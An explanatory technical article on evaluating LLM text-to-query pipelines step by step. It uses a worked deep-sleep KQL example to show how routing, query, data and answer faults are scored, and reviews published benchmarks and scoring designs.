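# Stage-by-stage evaluation of LLM text-to-query pipelines

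## What a text-to-query pipeline does and where it can go wrong

A text-to-query pipeline lets a person question a database in ordinary language. A language model turns the question into a query, a formal request that the database can execute. The database runs the query and returns rows of data, and a model then writes an answer from those rows. The query language is usually SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Some systems instead use Kusto Query Language (KQL), the language of Microsoft's databases for logs and time-stamped measurements.

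Text-to-query pipelines are now common commercial products. According to Microsoft, the data agent in Fabric, its data platform, chooses a data source, generates and validates a query, runs it and turns the result into a readable response. Kerner (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI launched a Data agent for its workplace assistant in September 2026 and published no benchmark for it. Anyone who builds or buys such a system needs to know how often its answers are right and which part to fix when they are wrong. A score for the final answer doesn't identify the faulty part, so stage-by-stage evaluation scores each step separately.

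### One question from start to finish

Suppose that a person who tracks sleep with a sensor under the mattress asks, on Thursday 3 December 2026, "How did my deep sleep this week compare with last week?" The case is adapted, with invented numbers, from Lee, Cho and colleagues' *SAGE* (2026), which describes a sleep-care assistant that writes KQL. The sensor's records sit in a table called `SleepNights`, which has one row per night. This week it holds three rows:

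| Night (date it began) | Device | DeepMinutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 November | Mattress sensor | 80 |
| Tuesday 1 December | Mattress sensor | 90 |
| Wednesday 2 December | Mattress sensor | 70 |

The average is 80 minutes. Last week has all seven nights, with an average of 70.

The pipeline first decides whether a message calls for data at all, a step called routing. If the database holds sleep records, a question about why regular bedtimes matter needs no query, and a question about coffee can't be answered from the data. Routers sometimes accept unsuitable questions and reject valid ones. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes an agent tested on 8.6 million Chicago crime records. Its router accepted a question only if it contained both an action phrase, such as "how many", and a data word, such as "crime". This rule rejected 8 of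 96 valid test questions in every run. One of them was "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?", which was rejected because "which" was not on the list of action phrases. No later step could recover these eight questions, so the agent's accuracy could not exceed 91.7%.

The model next chooses tables and columns. It works from the schema, which lists the database's tables, their columns and the kind of value each column holds. Here the match is easy, since "deep sleep" can only mean `DeepMinutes`. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) note in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* that in a larger database, a word like "name" may fit an actor's name in one table and a director's in another. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* a platform with 70,000 datasets, where one employee complained of similar tables that differed in whether they included logged-out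 users. A query on the wrong table would run without an error and return a believable number.

Some questions need data from two tables. If the user had asked about deep sleep after days with more than 10,000 steps, the query would need a join, which matches rows in the two tables by a shared value, here the date. Joins can multiply rows when a value occurs several times in both tables, and Xu and colleagues list this among the errors that can "silently invalidate results".

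With the table chosen, the model writes the query. A correct one for the sleep question is short:

```
SleepNights
| where Night >= datetime(2026-11-23) and Night < datetime(2026-12-03)
| extend Week = iff(Night >= datetime(2026-11-30), "this week", "last week")
| summarize AverageDeep = avg(DeepMinutes) by Week
```

Each line of KQL transforms the table that the line above produced. The `where` line is a filter, which keeps only the rows that meet a condition, here the nights from Monday of last week up to last night. The `extend` line adds a column that labels each night with its week. The `summarize` line is an aggregation, which collapses each group of rows into one figure.

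The user gave no dates, so the model had to supply them, and the user's wording does not fully determine them. *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025) notes that in North American usage "this week" can begin on Sunday or Monday. According to Microsoft, KQL's built-in function for finding the start of a week uses Sunday. The example assumes Monday, but a Sunday start would move the night of 29 November into this week, which would then have four nights instead of three, and could change both averages.

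The database then executes the query and returns either rows or an error. Here it returns two rows, 80 for this week and 70 for last week. How often execution fails depends heavily on the prompt and the model. When Rao and colleagues gave their model a one-sentence prompt and the table definitions, 33% of its queries failed to run, mostly because the column names were in capitals and the database reads unquoted names as lower case. A prompt with ten explicit rules cut the failures to 1%. Syntax errors are rare with newer models. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), they affected 2.6% of queries from Claude 5 and 1.0% from GPT 6, but 18–19% of these models' queries left out a dimension (a category such as region or year) that the question called for.

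Last, a model writes the answer: "You have averaged 80 minutes of deep sleep a night so far this week, up 10 minutes from last week." This step can misreport correct data, even when the answer contains only two numbers. In the Chicago experiments, one query returned a count of 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer gave 2,158,806. Of 849 answers that should have repeated a single large number, only 399 did so exactly. The copying errors stopped partway through the runs although nobody had changed the pipeline's code, so that rate is a poor guide to other systems. The model may also see only part of the result. In the Chicago experiments, it received the first ten rows of results that could run to 77. Microsoft caps the Fabric agent's responses at 25 rows, and this limit can carry over into its answers to follow-up questions.

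### Four faults in the same question

Lee and colleagues met the first three of the following faults when they tested their assistant. The numbers here belong to the invented example.

**(a) The query aggregates before it filters.** Suppose that the model puts the lines in the wrong order:

```
SleepNights
| summarize AverageDeep = avg(DeepMinutes)
| where Night >= datetime(2026-11-30)
```

The second line reduces the whole table to one row with one column, `AverageDeep`. Microsoft explains that the result of a `summarize` contains only the grouping columns and the computed figures. The query fails because the third line filters on `Night`, a column that no longer exists. People make this mistake too. In the Microsoft forum thread *'summarize' operator* (2018), someone replied to an analyst that after the first aggregation "you lose the TimeGenerated column". SQL fixes the order of its clauses,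 so the same mistake tends to appear in nested queries, when an inner query drops a column that the outer query uses.

Evaluations use different names for this kind of failure, so comparing their error categories can mislead. Lee and colleagues count it as a syntax error. Microsoft lists the database's message for an unresolvable column under "semantic error", but *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on learning from failed queries, uses that term for a query that runs and returns incorrect data. It is safer to record whether the query ran.

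**(b) "This week" runs on to next Sunday.** The model interprets "this week" as the full calendar week, Monday 30 November to Sunday 6 December, and sets the filter's upper limit accordingly. The query runs, and because there are no rows for future nights, the average is still 80 and the user still reads "up 10 minutes". Now suppose the model instead calculates the nightly figure by dividing each week's total minutes by seven. This gives the correct 70 for last week, but 240 divided by 7, or about 34, for this week, so the user is wrongly told that deep sleep has fallen by 36 minutes a night. The model misreads "this week" in the same way in both cases, but the mistake changes the answer only in the second.

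**(c) A second device logged the same nights.** On Monday the user also began to wear a watch, which recorded 76, 92 and 72 minutes. The table now has six rows for three nights, and the query has no rule for choosing between devices. The watch's minutes also add up to 240, so the average over six rows happens to stay at 80. But the total doubles, so a user who asks how much deep sleep they have had so far this week is told 480 minutes (eight hours) instead of four hours. If the watch had missed Wednesday night, the average would have risen to 81.6, an error small enough that few users would question it.

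Duplicates like these are a common problem in health data. Android Developers' *Develop Sleep Experiences with Health Connect*, a guide to Android's shared store of health records, warns that overlapping sleep sessions can cause conflicts in summary calculations.

**(d) The data are right but the answer is wrong.** The query is correct and the database returns 80 and 70, but the model writes that deep sleep is "down 10 minutes". The model gets the size of the difference right but the direction wrong, and for this question the direction is most of what the user wanted to know.

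### Why one score cannot tell them apart

To grade any of this an evaluator needs something to compare it with. The usual reference is a gold query, which a person writes for a test question and which returns the right data, called the gold result. OpenAI tests its in-house agent against "golden" SQL of this kind, Xu and colleagues report. Software can compare two sets of rows, but prose is harder to compare, so many evaluators turn to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. An end-to-end score takes only the last thing the pipeline produced, the written answer, and marks it right or wrong. For the faults above, the marks would be these:

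| Fault | Database returns | User reads | End-to-end mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Aggregates before filtering | An error | No answer | Wrong |
| (b) Week runs to Sunday, average | 80 and 70 | Up 10 minutes | Right |
| (b) Week runs to Sunday, total divided by seven | 34 and 70 | Down 36 minutes | Wrong |
| (c) Second device, average | 80 and 70 | Up 10 minutes | Right |
| (c) Second device, total | 480 | Eight hours this week | Wrong |
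| (d) Answer reverses the direction | 80 and 70 | Down 10 minutes | Wrong |

Two of the six answers are right, but every row contains a fault, and both right answers come from faulty queries. The date range in (b) will mislead the user when a query divides the week's total by seven, and the duplicate rows in (c) will mislead the user when a question requires a total. Among the wrong answers, the error in "down 36 minutes" began in the query, while the error in "down 10 minutes" began in the last sentence the pipeline wrote. The two look like the same kind of mistake, and even a more careful judge could not distinguish them, because the answers don't show where each error began.

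It matters because a fix for one fault does not fix the next. For (a), Lee and colleagues plan to add a "filter-then-aggregate" rule to the prompt. Another option is a retry loop, which returns the database's error message to the model and asks for a corrected query. In the Chicago experiments, a retry loop got all 160 queries that had failed validation to run, but Rao and colleagues did not record how many of them then returned the right data. A retry loop cannot help with (b), which produces no error message. For (b), the planned fix is a separate module that converts phrases like "this week" into fixed dates.

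Correcting the dates would not remove the duplicate rows in (c). Removing them requires a rule about which device takes priority, and Health Connect's ranking of apps could serve as a model. According to Android Developers' *Read aggregated data*, the user ranks the apps that record sleep, and when several have logged the same data, the total includes only the data from the highest-ranked app.

Changing the query cannot fix (d). Rao and colleagues suggest automatically checking that every number in an answer appears in the returned rows, which would have caught the miscopied arrests. That check could not verify the sleep answer, because 10 appears in neither row, so it would flag both "up 10 minutes" and "down 10 minutes". A useful check for that answer has to recompute the difference and its sign.

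Even failures that end in a database error can need different treatments. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) describes an agent that sorts failed queries into more than 15 error types. When a table or column is missing, the agent fetches more of the schema, on the assumption that the model lacked context. For other errors, it has the model revise the query in place. An agent like this would probably classify fault (a) as a missing column and fetch more of the schema, even though `Night` was already in the schema and the query's second line had dropped it.

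## Choosing the scores and deciding which depend on which

To separate the four faults, an evaluator needs a score for each step and a rule for handling the later scores when an earlier one fails. If a query doesn't run, there are no data to check for correctness. If it runs but covers the wrong dates, evaluators differ on whether to score the data it returns.

### The sleep assistant's four scores

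Lee and colleagues presented SAGE, the sleep-care assistant behind the running example, as an extended abstract at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. The assistant collects data from a mattress sensor and a watch, stores them in Azure Data Explorer, a Microsoft database that executes KQL, and answers questions over WhatsApp. Its designers chose KQL partly because its line-by-line structure suits a model that reasons in steps, which they expected to keep syntax errors rare. They use four scores:

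- M1, the executable query rate, is the share of generated queries that the database executes without a syntax error.
- M2, query intent match, records whether the query reflects what the user asked for, such as the right period and comparison. The evaluator judges this whether or not the query ran.
- M3, data retrieval correctness, records whether the returned results match figures that the researchers calculated by hand. It covers only queries that ran.
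- M4, response faithfulness, records whether the written answer describes the retrieved data without distortion. It also covers only queries that ran.

For a single question, each score becomes a mark of 1 or 0. Call the generated query *q*, the data it returns *T*, the gold result *T\** and the written answer *A*. Then:

- R = 1 if the database executes *q* and returns a result, even an empty one.
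- I = 1 if *q* asks for the measure, period, filters and comparison that the question calls for.
- D = 1 if *T* matches *T\**.
- F = 1 if *A* reports *T* without distortion.

When R = 0 there is no *T*, so D and F have no value. These missing values are left out of the averages, because counting them as zeros would lower the averages. If a test has *N* questions and *n* of the queries run, M1 and M2 are the totals of R and I divided by *N*, while M3 and M4 are the totals of D and F divided by *n*.

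F compares the answer with the returned data, not with the gold result. An answer that accurately reports wrong data therefore passes F, while the data fails D. The user gets a right answer when R, D and F all equal 1. Intent is not part of that condition because a query written for the wrong question can still return the right figures by chance.

Lee and colleagues count M3 and M4 as passed if a query misses the user's intent but returns the correct result. Taken literally, this rule would pass M4 without anyone reading the answer, so a query with the wrong dates but the right figures would pass M4 even if the answer reversed the comparison. The definition of M4 suggests a narrower reading, in which an intent failure does not by itself fail D or F, and the evaluator still checks both.

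The researchers tested the assistant on 90 questions that a language model wrote from representative examples. Thirty asked for a single figure, such as last night's deep sleep, thirty asked for a comparison, and thirty asked about periods with no records, where the assistant should say that no data exist. The assistant scored 100% on all four measures for simple questions and for "most" comparative ones. The failures were on complex comparisons between periods and on questions with several conditions. Lee and colleagues assign fault (a), aggregating before filtering, to M1. They assign fault (b), the week that runs into the future, and fault (c), the duplicate device records, to M2. They describe no failures of M3 or M4.

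The SAGE paper gives no failure counts for any stage. "Most" of 30 comparative questions could mean anything from 16 to 29, and the paper does not report results for the no-data questions separately. Readers also can't work out how many queries failed on intent but still returned the right data, which is the case its special rule covers. SAGE is therefore more useful as a scoring scheme than as evidence of how often such a pipeline succeeds.

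### The deep-sleep faults under these rules

The SAGE rules give the faults from the running example these marks:

| Fault | Runs (R) | Intent (I) | Data (D) | Faithfulness (F) | User gets a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Aggregates before filtering | 0 | 0 | – | – | No |
| (b) Week runs to Sunday, average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (b) Week runs to Sunday, total divided by seven | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
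| (c) Second device, average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (c) Second device, total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| (d) Answer reverses the direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Fault (b) can fail the intent score but pass the data score. The date range is wrong, so I = 0, but the averages still match the gold result and the answer reports them accurately, so D = 1 and F = 1. Only the intent score shows that the model misread the week. When the query divides the total by seven, D falls to 0, but F stays at 1 because the answer accurately reports the wrong data.

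Fault (a) shows why it can be worth judging the intent of a query that never ran. Its query filters for this week and leaves out last week, so it would have failed intent even with its lines in the right order. If it had covered both weeks and only the order had been wrong, a sensible rule would be to pass the intent if the measure, period, filters and comparison were all recognisable in the query, since R already records the broken order.

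Faulty queries are especially likely to pass by accident on questions about missing data. The gold result is empty, so any query that returns nothing because of a mistake gets D = 1. This can easily happen in KQL, where a query that filters on the wrong column "silently returns no rows", as Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*. A third of SAGE's test questions are about missing records, and for these the data score alone can't distinguish a good query from one with a broken filter.

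### Three ways to connect the scores

An evaluator can treat the four scores as independent, let only R act as a gate, or require each output to pass every earlier score before it gets the next one. The choice can change the results a great deal. If the six outputs in the table above were the whole test, the pass rates would be:

| Design | Runs | Intent | Data | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
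| Independent (missing data count as a failure) | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gate on running only | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Full chain | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The same six outputs score 50%, 60% or 100% for data, and 67%, 80% or 0% for faithfulness.

With independent scores, every question counts in every rate, so all four rates have the same denominator and are easy to compare. But a query that fails to run also loses its data and faithfulness marks, so someone who reads "3 of 6" for data can't tell that two queries returned wrong data and one returned nothing. The evaluator could avoid this by giving each step known-good input, such as by having the model write its answer from the gold result. That measures how well the step works alone, but in use the step will often receive faulty input.

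SAGE stops scoring a query only if it fails to run. *BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating business data agents, also stops scoring a query that fails to execute. SAGE's rule keeps the combinations that matter most for repairing a pipeline, such as right data from a misread question, or a faithful report of wrong data. It also separates queries that returned nothing from queries that returned something wrong. The score of 3 of 5 for data includes two faulty queries that returned the right data by luck, which a reader can't tell from the averages alone. The evaluator should therefore publish how many questions had each combination of marks as well as the four rates.

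In a full chain, evaluators judge a query's intent only if it runs, check its data only if it passes intent, and read the answer only if the data is correct. Each question then has at most one recorded failure, the earliest, which keeps the report simple. But the chain doesn't record what happened after that failure. In the example, all four versions of (b) and (c) stop at intent and look the same, although two of them gave the user a right answer. Those were the only right answers among the six outputs, and none of the six passes the whole chain. The faithfulness score is based on a single answer, so it is almost no evidence of how well the model writes answers.

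Conditional scores are also easy to misread. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) scores AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. It first checks whether the list of page elements given to the agent contains the right one. The next score, for the agent's planned action, is defined only over cases where the list does. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 74.44% on the element list and 70.17% on planning, and the paper concludes that nearly 30% of tasks fail through flawed initial reasoning. That conclusion requires a planning score computed over all tasks. If the score is conditional, as defined, only about 52% of cases passed both checks (0.7444 × 0.7017), and nearly 48% had failed by the end of planning. Printing the denominator next to each rate would have shown which figure is right.

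For most evaluations, the gate on running is the best way to collect the marks. An evaluator who has recorded R, I, D and F for every question can compute the full chain's rates afterwards. One who followed the chain can't compute the gate's rates, because they never checked the data from queries that failed on intent. The main argument for a chain is that it saves work for the person or LLM judge who has to read the queries and answers. That argument doesn't apply to D, because software can compare two sets of rows with very little computation.

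### Scoring whether the query runs

The most direct way to score R is to execute the query, as SAGE does. Some evaluations of KQL use software to inspect the query instead. *Xpert* (2023), which recommends queries to engineers who handle incidents, first applies KQL's syntax checker and then checks that the operations suit the columns' data types. Muzammil and colleagues use Microsoft's KQL parser to check the grammar and verify that every column exists in the tables the query names. These checks need no access to the data, but they can't detect a query that takes too long or exhausts the database's memory, so their pass rate will tend to be higher than the share of queries that run successfully.

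A single pass rate hides useful differences. Muzammil and colleagues tested models on 230 questions about Microsoft security logs. When GPT-4o saw only the question, 97% of its queries were grammatical but only 27% were valid against the schema. When a fuller pipeline gave it the relevant tables and some examples, and repaired faulty queries, 96% were grammatical and 88% were valid. An evaluator who tracked only syntax would have recorded a slight decline and missed the improvement in schema validity.

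It helps to record one of these outcomes for every attempt:

| Outcome | Example for the deep-sleep question | R |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, no query | The pipeline replies that it can't answer questions about sleep | 0 |
| Parse error | A bracket is missing | 0 |
| Unknown table or column | The query filters on `Night` after `summarize` has removed it | 0 |
| Runtime error | The database runs out of memory partway through | 0 |
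| Timeout | The query exceeds the time limit | 0 |
| Empty result | The query runs and no rows match | 1 |
| Result with rows | The query returns 80 and 70 | 1 |

*NL2SQLBench* (Hou, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list to compare ten published text-to-SQL methods on BIRD, which has 1,534 questions on varied databases, and ScienceBenchmark, which has 299 questions on three scientific ones. It divides queries into correct, incorrect and error, so that the three rates add up to 100%, and then sorts the errors by type. The types matter because they call for different fixes, as the breakdown in the extended version of *NL2SQLBench* (2026) shows. On ScienceBenchmark, with the model DeepSeek-V3, the method CHESS had errors in 6.69% of its queries, nearly all of them timeouts (6.02%), so it needs faster queries or a longer time limit. Another method, GSR, had errors in 12.04%, nearly all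 of them missing tables or columns (11.04%), so it needs better information about the schema.

Whether a query times out depends on the time limit and the server load as well as the query itself, so the evaluator should publish the limit. A slow query may still be correct, which the evaluator can check by running it again without the limit. The evaluator should also rerun questions that failed because of the test setup, such as a dropped connection, since the model did not cause those failures.

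A large "other" category may hide such problems. In the extended version of the NL2SQLBench paper, 32.44% of OpenSearch-SQL's queries on ScienceBenchmark fall under "other" errors, and the method's total error rate is 34.45%. The conference version gives a total of 3.68% for the same method, model and test set. Whatever the reason for the difference, an evaluator who finds a third of all queries under "other" should read the error messages before attributing the errors to the model.

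Refusals need separate treatment because some of them are correct. Besides 150 ordinary questions, Serrao and colleagues gave their agent 20 requests it should decline. Twelve were outside the agent's scope, and eight would have damaged the database, for instance by deleting a table. These requests have no gold query, so the researchers excluded them from every execution accuracy figure and scored only whether the agent refused, which it did for all 20. Refusing a valid question is a failure, so it belongs in the main test as R = 0. The intent score is then undefined because there is no query to judge.

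### Why running is a weak signal

A pipeline can have a high executable query rate even when many of its queries return the wrong data. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested a tool that reads the table and column names from a live Oracle database, adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt, and checks the columns in each query before it runs. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote queries for 500 questions about a standard set of supply-chain tables. Of the 500 queries, 487 ran and 13 produced a database error. Only 313 returned the same data as the gold query, so 174 ran normally but returned data that did not match.

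The study's terms could mislead readers who compare it with other work. Mishra and colleagues define "execution accuracy" as the share of queries that run without an error, which is 97.4%. In most text-to-SQL research, including NL2SQLBench, the term means the share of questions whose results match the gold result. SAL scores 62.6% by that definition, a figure Mishra and colleagues call "execution-grounded truth".

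The researchers also ran the 500 questions with less help for the model:

| What the model received | Queries that ran | Right data | Right data among queries that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| A fixed, hand-written schema description | 475 | 310 | 65% |
| Columns chosen by SAL's first version | 475 | 292 | 61% |
| Columns chosen by SAL's second version | 487 | 313 | 64% |

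The hand-written description and SAL's first version led to the same number of queries that ran, but the description led to 18 more correct results. Someone who looked only at the executable query rate would have judged them equal.

Running was a strong signal of correctness only when the model knew nothing about the schema. In that case, only 12 of its queries ran, for questions that happened to name a table, and 11 were right. Once the model had the column names, it could write queries that ran for much harder questions, but many of them were wrong. With SAL's second version, 96% of the simple questions, 95% of the medium ones and 40.7% of the complex ones got the right data. Running thus becomes a weaker signal of correctness as pipelines get better at writing queries that run.

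Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is sensitive to column order and rounding, so some of the 174 mismatches may be correct results. They also tested one small model once, on a single schema, with questions they wrote themselves. The exact proportions will not carry over to other pipelines, but other studies have found the same imbalance. In NL2SQLBench, the method that did best on BIRD with DeepSeek-V3 returned the right data for 66.10% of questions on its first candidate query, wrong data for 30.83% and an error for 3.06%. Hou and colleagues found faulty gold queries in BIRD, so some of the queries marked wrong are correct. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* found far more missing dimensions than syntax errors in queries from Claude 5 and GPT 6, so the problem remains in newer models.

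In KQL too, a query can name only real columns and still read the wrong table. In the fuller pipeline that Muzammil and colleagues tested, GPT-4o scored 0.88 for schema validity, but 0.70 for reading the right tables and 0.39 for filtering on the same columns as the reference query. The filter score understates how often the queries were right, because it also penalises harmless extra conditions.

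### First attempts and retries

Many pipelines correct a query before the user sees an answer, so a single score for R could describe either the first attempt or the final one. The evaluator should report both. The final score reflects what the user experiences, and the first-attempt score shows how much the pipeline depends on corrections, which take time and money.

Of SAL's 313 right results, 276 came from the first attempt. Another 22 came after the tool automatically rewrote a column name, for instance by restoring a missing prefix, and 15 came after the model received a list of its invalid columns and tried again. These corrections raised the share of right results from 55.2% to 62.6%. The breakdown covers only the right results, so it doesn't show how many corrected queries ran but returned wrong data.

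A retry loop in a test must also use only information that the pipeline would have when deployed. Mishra and colleagues included one retry that broke this rule. When a query's result differed from the gold result, the model received a message that its data were wrong, along with the expected number of rows. A deployed pipeline couldn't provide that message, because users' questions come without gold results. The retry fixed none of the 174 mismatches, so it didn't inflate the score, but it might have with a stronger model.

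Revision can also break correct queries. Hou and colleagues measured how often a revision step fixed faulty queries and how often it broke correct ones. The clearest case of harm is GSR's revision step with DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceBenchmark, where the published rates work out to 121 correct queries out of 299 before revision and 91 after. The step repaired 32 faulty queries (12 that had produced errors and 20 that had returned wrong data) but broke 62 correct ones (28 then returned wrong data and 34 produced errors).

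An evaluator who counted only the repairs would have called this step a success. A loop that starts only after a database error is safer because it doesn't change queries that already run. For any step that does revise such queries, the evaluator needs each question's score before and after the step.

### When to score another step

Four scores are enough for the sleep example, where the schema is small and one prompt produces the query. A larger pipeline may have separate steps that choose tables or decide whether a question needs data at all. A step is worth scoring separately if the evaluator can record its output and compare it with a reference, and if a low score would lead the team to a different repair. Recording the output is usually easier than comparing it. For each module, NL2SQLBench stores the question, the tables or query it produced, and the number of model calls and tokens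 (the units of text that providers charge for).

Table selection is the most common addition. Hou and colleagues score it against the tables and columns in the gold query. Recall is the share of those tables or columns that the step selected, and precision is the share of its selections that the gold query uses. To find out how much selection matters, they also gave some methods exactly the right tables and columns. TA-SQL's accuracy on BIRD rose from 59.71% to 69.10%, and that of a weaker method, C3-SQL, rose from 37.94% to 45.63%. About 31% of TA-SQL's queries still failed. A team can run this experiment on a sample of questions before deciding whether to score table selection on the whole test.

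Incomplete table selection should not be another reason to stop scoring, because the final query may still be correct. In the extended version of the paper, DIN-SQL wrote a correct query for 69.22% of questions when its selection step found everything the gold query used, and for 39.10% when it missed something. For OpenSearch-SQL, the figures were 67.63% and 48.36%. Queries probably succeed after an incomplete selection in part because a query that uses different columns can return the same data. The comparison overstates the damage from poor selection, because questions whose columns are hard to find are probably harder in other ways too.

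Recall matters more than precision in schema selection, because a missing table can make a correct query impossible, while unneeded tables make prompts longer and more expensive. A threshold on F1, which combines precision and recall, can therefore mislead. *NL2SQLBench* suggests, as an example, that a team should treat schema selection as the main problem if its F1 is below 75%. But in its own results with DeepSeek-V3 on BIRD, OpenSearch-SQL had a table F1 of only 46.72% and the highest final accuracy of the ten methods, at 68.19%. Its F1 was low because it selected many tables it didn't need, but it found 99.62% of the tables it did need. TA-SQL had a table F1 of 93.77% and a final accuracy of 59.71%.

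If a single prompt chooses the tables and writes the query, there is no separate table-selection step to score. The evaluator can still compare the table names in the finished query with those in the gold query, as Muzammil and colleagues do. The result is a detail of the intent score and does not need its own stage.

Routing needs a score whenever the pipeline can decide not to query the database, and the test must include both questions that should lead to a query and questions that should not. SAGE's test contained only questions that need data. Lee and colleagues left out general conversation and unsupported requests because these "tend to operate stably", so their results don't measure whether the assistant would try to answer a question about coffee from its sleep records. Rao and colleagues' router rejected eight valid questions. Without a routing score, these would have counted as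 queries that failed to run, and the team might have spent its time rewriting the query prompt.

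## Building the test questions and reference answers

Each score needs its own reference material. Evaluators need a database that will run the query for R, a description of what the user wanted for I, the right data for D, and the facts an answer must include for F.

Public benchmarks rarely supply all of this. According to the notice that BIRD's maintainers (2025) published with a corrected set of questions, each record has an identifier, a question, the name of its database, a gold query, a difficulty level and, where needed, "evidence" that defines a term. These fields are enough to score R and D, but an evaluator who wants to score intent or the written answer has to add the rest.

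### What one test record holds

A complete record for the deep-sleep question could look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | "How did my deep sleep this week compare with last week?" |
| Type | Comparative |
| Today | Thursday 3 December 2026, 9 a.m., in the user's time zone |
| Database | Frozen copy of `SleepNights` with 13 rows: ten nights from the mattress sensor (23 November to 2 December) and three from the watch (30 November to 2 December) |
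| Conventions | Weeks start on Monday; a night belongs to the date it began; the mattress sensor takes priority over the watch |
| Intent: measure | Average minutes of deep sleep per night |
| Intent: period | 30 November to 2 December, and 23 to 29 November |
| Intent: filters | One device per night |
| Intent: comparison | This week's average minus last week's |
| Gold query | The query below |
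| Gold result | This week 80, last week 70 |
| Facts the answer must state | Deep sleep is up on last week, by 10 minutes a night |

The gold query now has a line that picks the device, which is enough here because the mattress sensor missed no nights:

```
SleepNights
| where Device == "Mattress sensor"
| where Night >= datetime(2026-11-23) and Night < datetime(2026-12-03)
| extend Week = iff(Night >= datetime(2026-11-30), "this week", "last week")
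| summarize AverageDeep = avg(DeepMinutes) by Week
```

The only difference between the frozen copy and the earlier example is the watch's reading for Wednesday, which is 60 minutes instead of 72. This change makes a query that mixes the two devices return 78 and fail, when it would otherwise return 80 and pass. No extra row can expose a query whose week runs to Sunday, because a realistic copy has no nights after "today". If the team made the copy a week later and left the new nights in, a correct query with no upper date limit would wrongly fail.

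The fixed date has to be used both in the pipeline's prompt and when the query runs. A KQL query that calls `now()` reads the server's clock, so the evaluator has to substitute the fixed date before running it. Gold queries can have the same problem. Spider 2.0-Snow is a benchmark of 547 questions on business databases hosted by Snowflake, a commercial data platform. One of its gold queries computed people's ages from the current date, so every age in the result rose by one each year. Emergence AI's *Spider2-E*, a corrected version of the benchmark, fixes the year at 2025.

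A gold result is only valid for the data that produced it, and that data can also change. For *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, Emergence AI, which develops AI agents, examined all 32 of its results on Spider 2.0-Snow that did not exactly match the gold results. It attributed 20 to data that had changed since the benchmark's makers stored the results, five to differences between database systems, three to databases that their publishers had withdrawn, and four to faulty queries. The company was judging its own system's failures, and some cases are debatable. For example, one of the 20 is an account balance with the opposite sign, which Emergence AI concedes may come from the calculation. The company removed the 20 questions because new gold results would soon have gone out of date too.

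The intent statement should be written before the gold query, ideally by a different person. A gold query is only one way of answering a question. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) gives the example "List the names of all the people". A query could return first names only, first and last names in two columns, or both joined in one column. If the record holds a single gold query and the comparison is strict, two of these three results fail.

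An evaluator can deal with this by accepting several gold queries or by fixing a convention. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, does both. It sets conventions for choices that affect nearly every question, such as whether to round figures or return ties, and puts them in one list that the model can see. For choices specific to one question, it provides a gold query for each reading. Its example is "How many GitHub issues are opened in 2025?", which may or may not include old issues reopened that year. In the sleep record, the Monday start is a convention, so the pipeline must receive it. Otherwise the test would penalise a model for failing to guess it.

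### Question types that exercise every stage

A test made up of easy lookups says little about joins or comparisons, and one made up of answerable questions can't test refusals. These six types cover the stages between them:

| Type | Example | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | How much deep sleep did I get last night? | Choice of table and column |
| Comparative | How did my deep sleep this week compare with last week? | Periods in the query, and the direction of the difference in the answer |
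| Several conditions | How much deep sleep do I get on weekdays after more than 10,000 steps? | Joins and filters |
| Ambiguous | Did I sleep better in November? | Whether the pipeline picks a sensible reading or asks |
| No data | How did I sleep on 1 March? (before the user had a sensor) | Whether the answer admits that there are no records |
| Out of scope | How much coffee did I drink yesterday? | Routing |

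The record should include each question's type so that the team can report results by type. A team on a larger project may want finer types. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* has eight, ranging from looking up one value to aggregating over joined tables. Its test questions come from six subject areas, such as energy and education, that are absent from the training questions. A team with a single database can't separate subjects as cleanly, but it can at least keep test questions out of the examples in its prompts.

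Ambiguous questions take a long time to prepare. Hu and colleagues spent an average of 2.5 hours annotating each one, and their 101 questions required 413 different queries. This work let them distinguish misreading a question from failing to write the query. DeepSeek-V3.1 returned the right data for 49.5% of the tasks when it was given the intended meaning, but for 23.5% when it had to work out the meaning itself, with the option of asking a simulated user. A test with only clear questions would not have measured the difficulty of working out the meaning.

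When no records match a question, the gold result is empty, and the comparison software has to accept an empty result as correct. Spider 2.0's original scoring script failed every query that returned no rows, even when the gold result was also empty. Emergence AI changed this in its own version. A query with a broken filter can also pass by returning nothing. To catch this, the evaluator can pair each no-data question with one that is worded the same but uses a date with records. A pipeline that filters on the wrong column will pass the no-data question and fail the other.

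### Model-written questions and real ones

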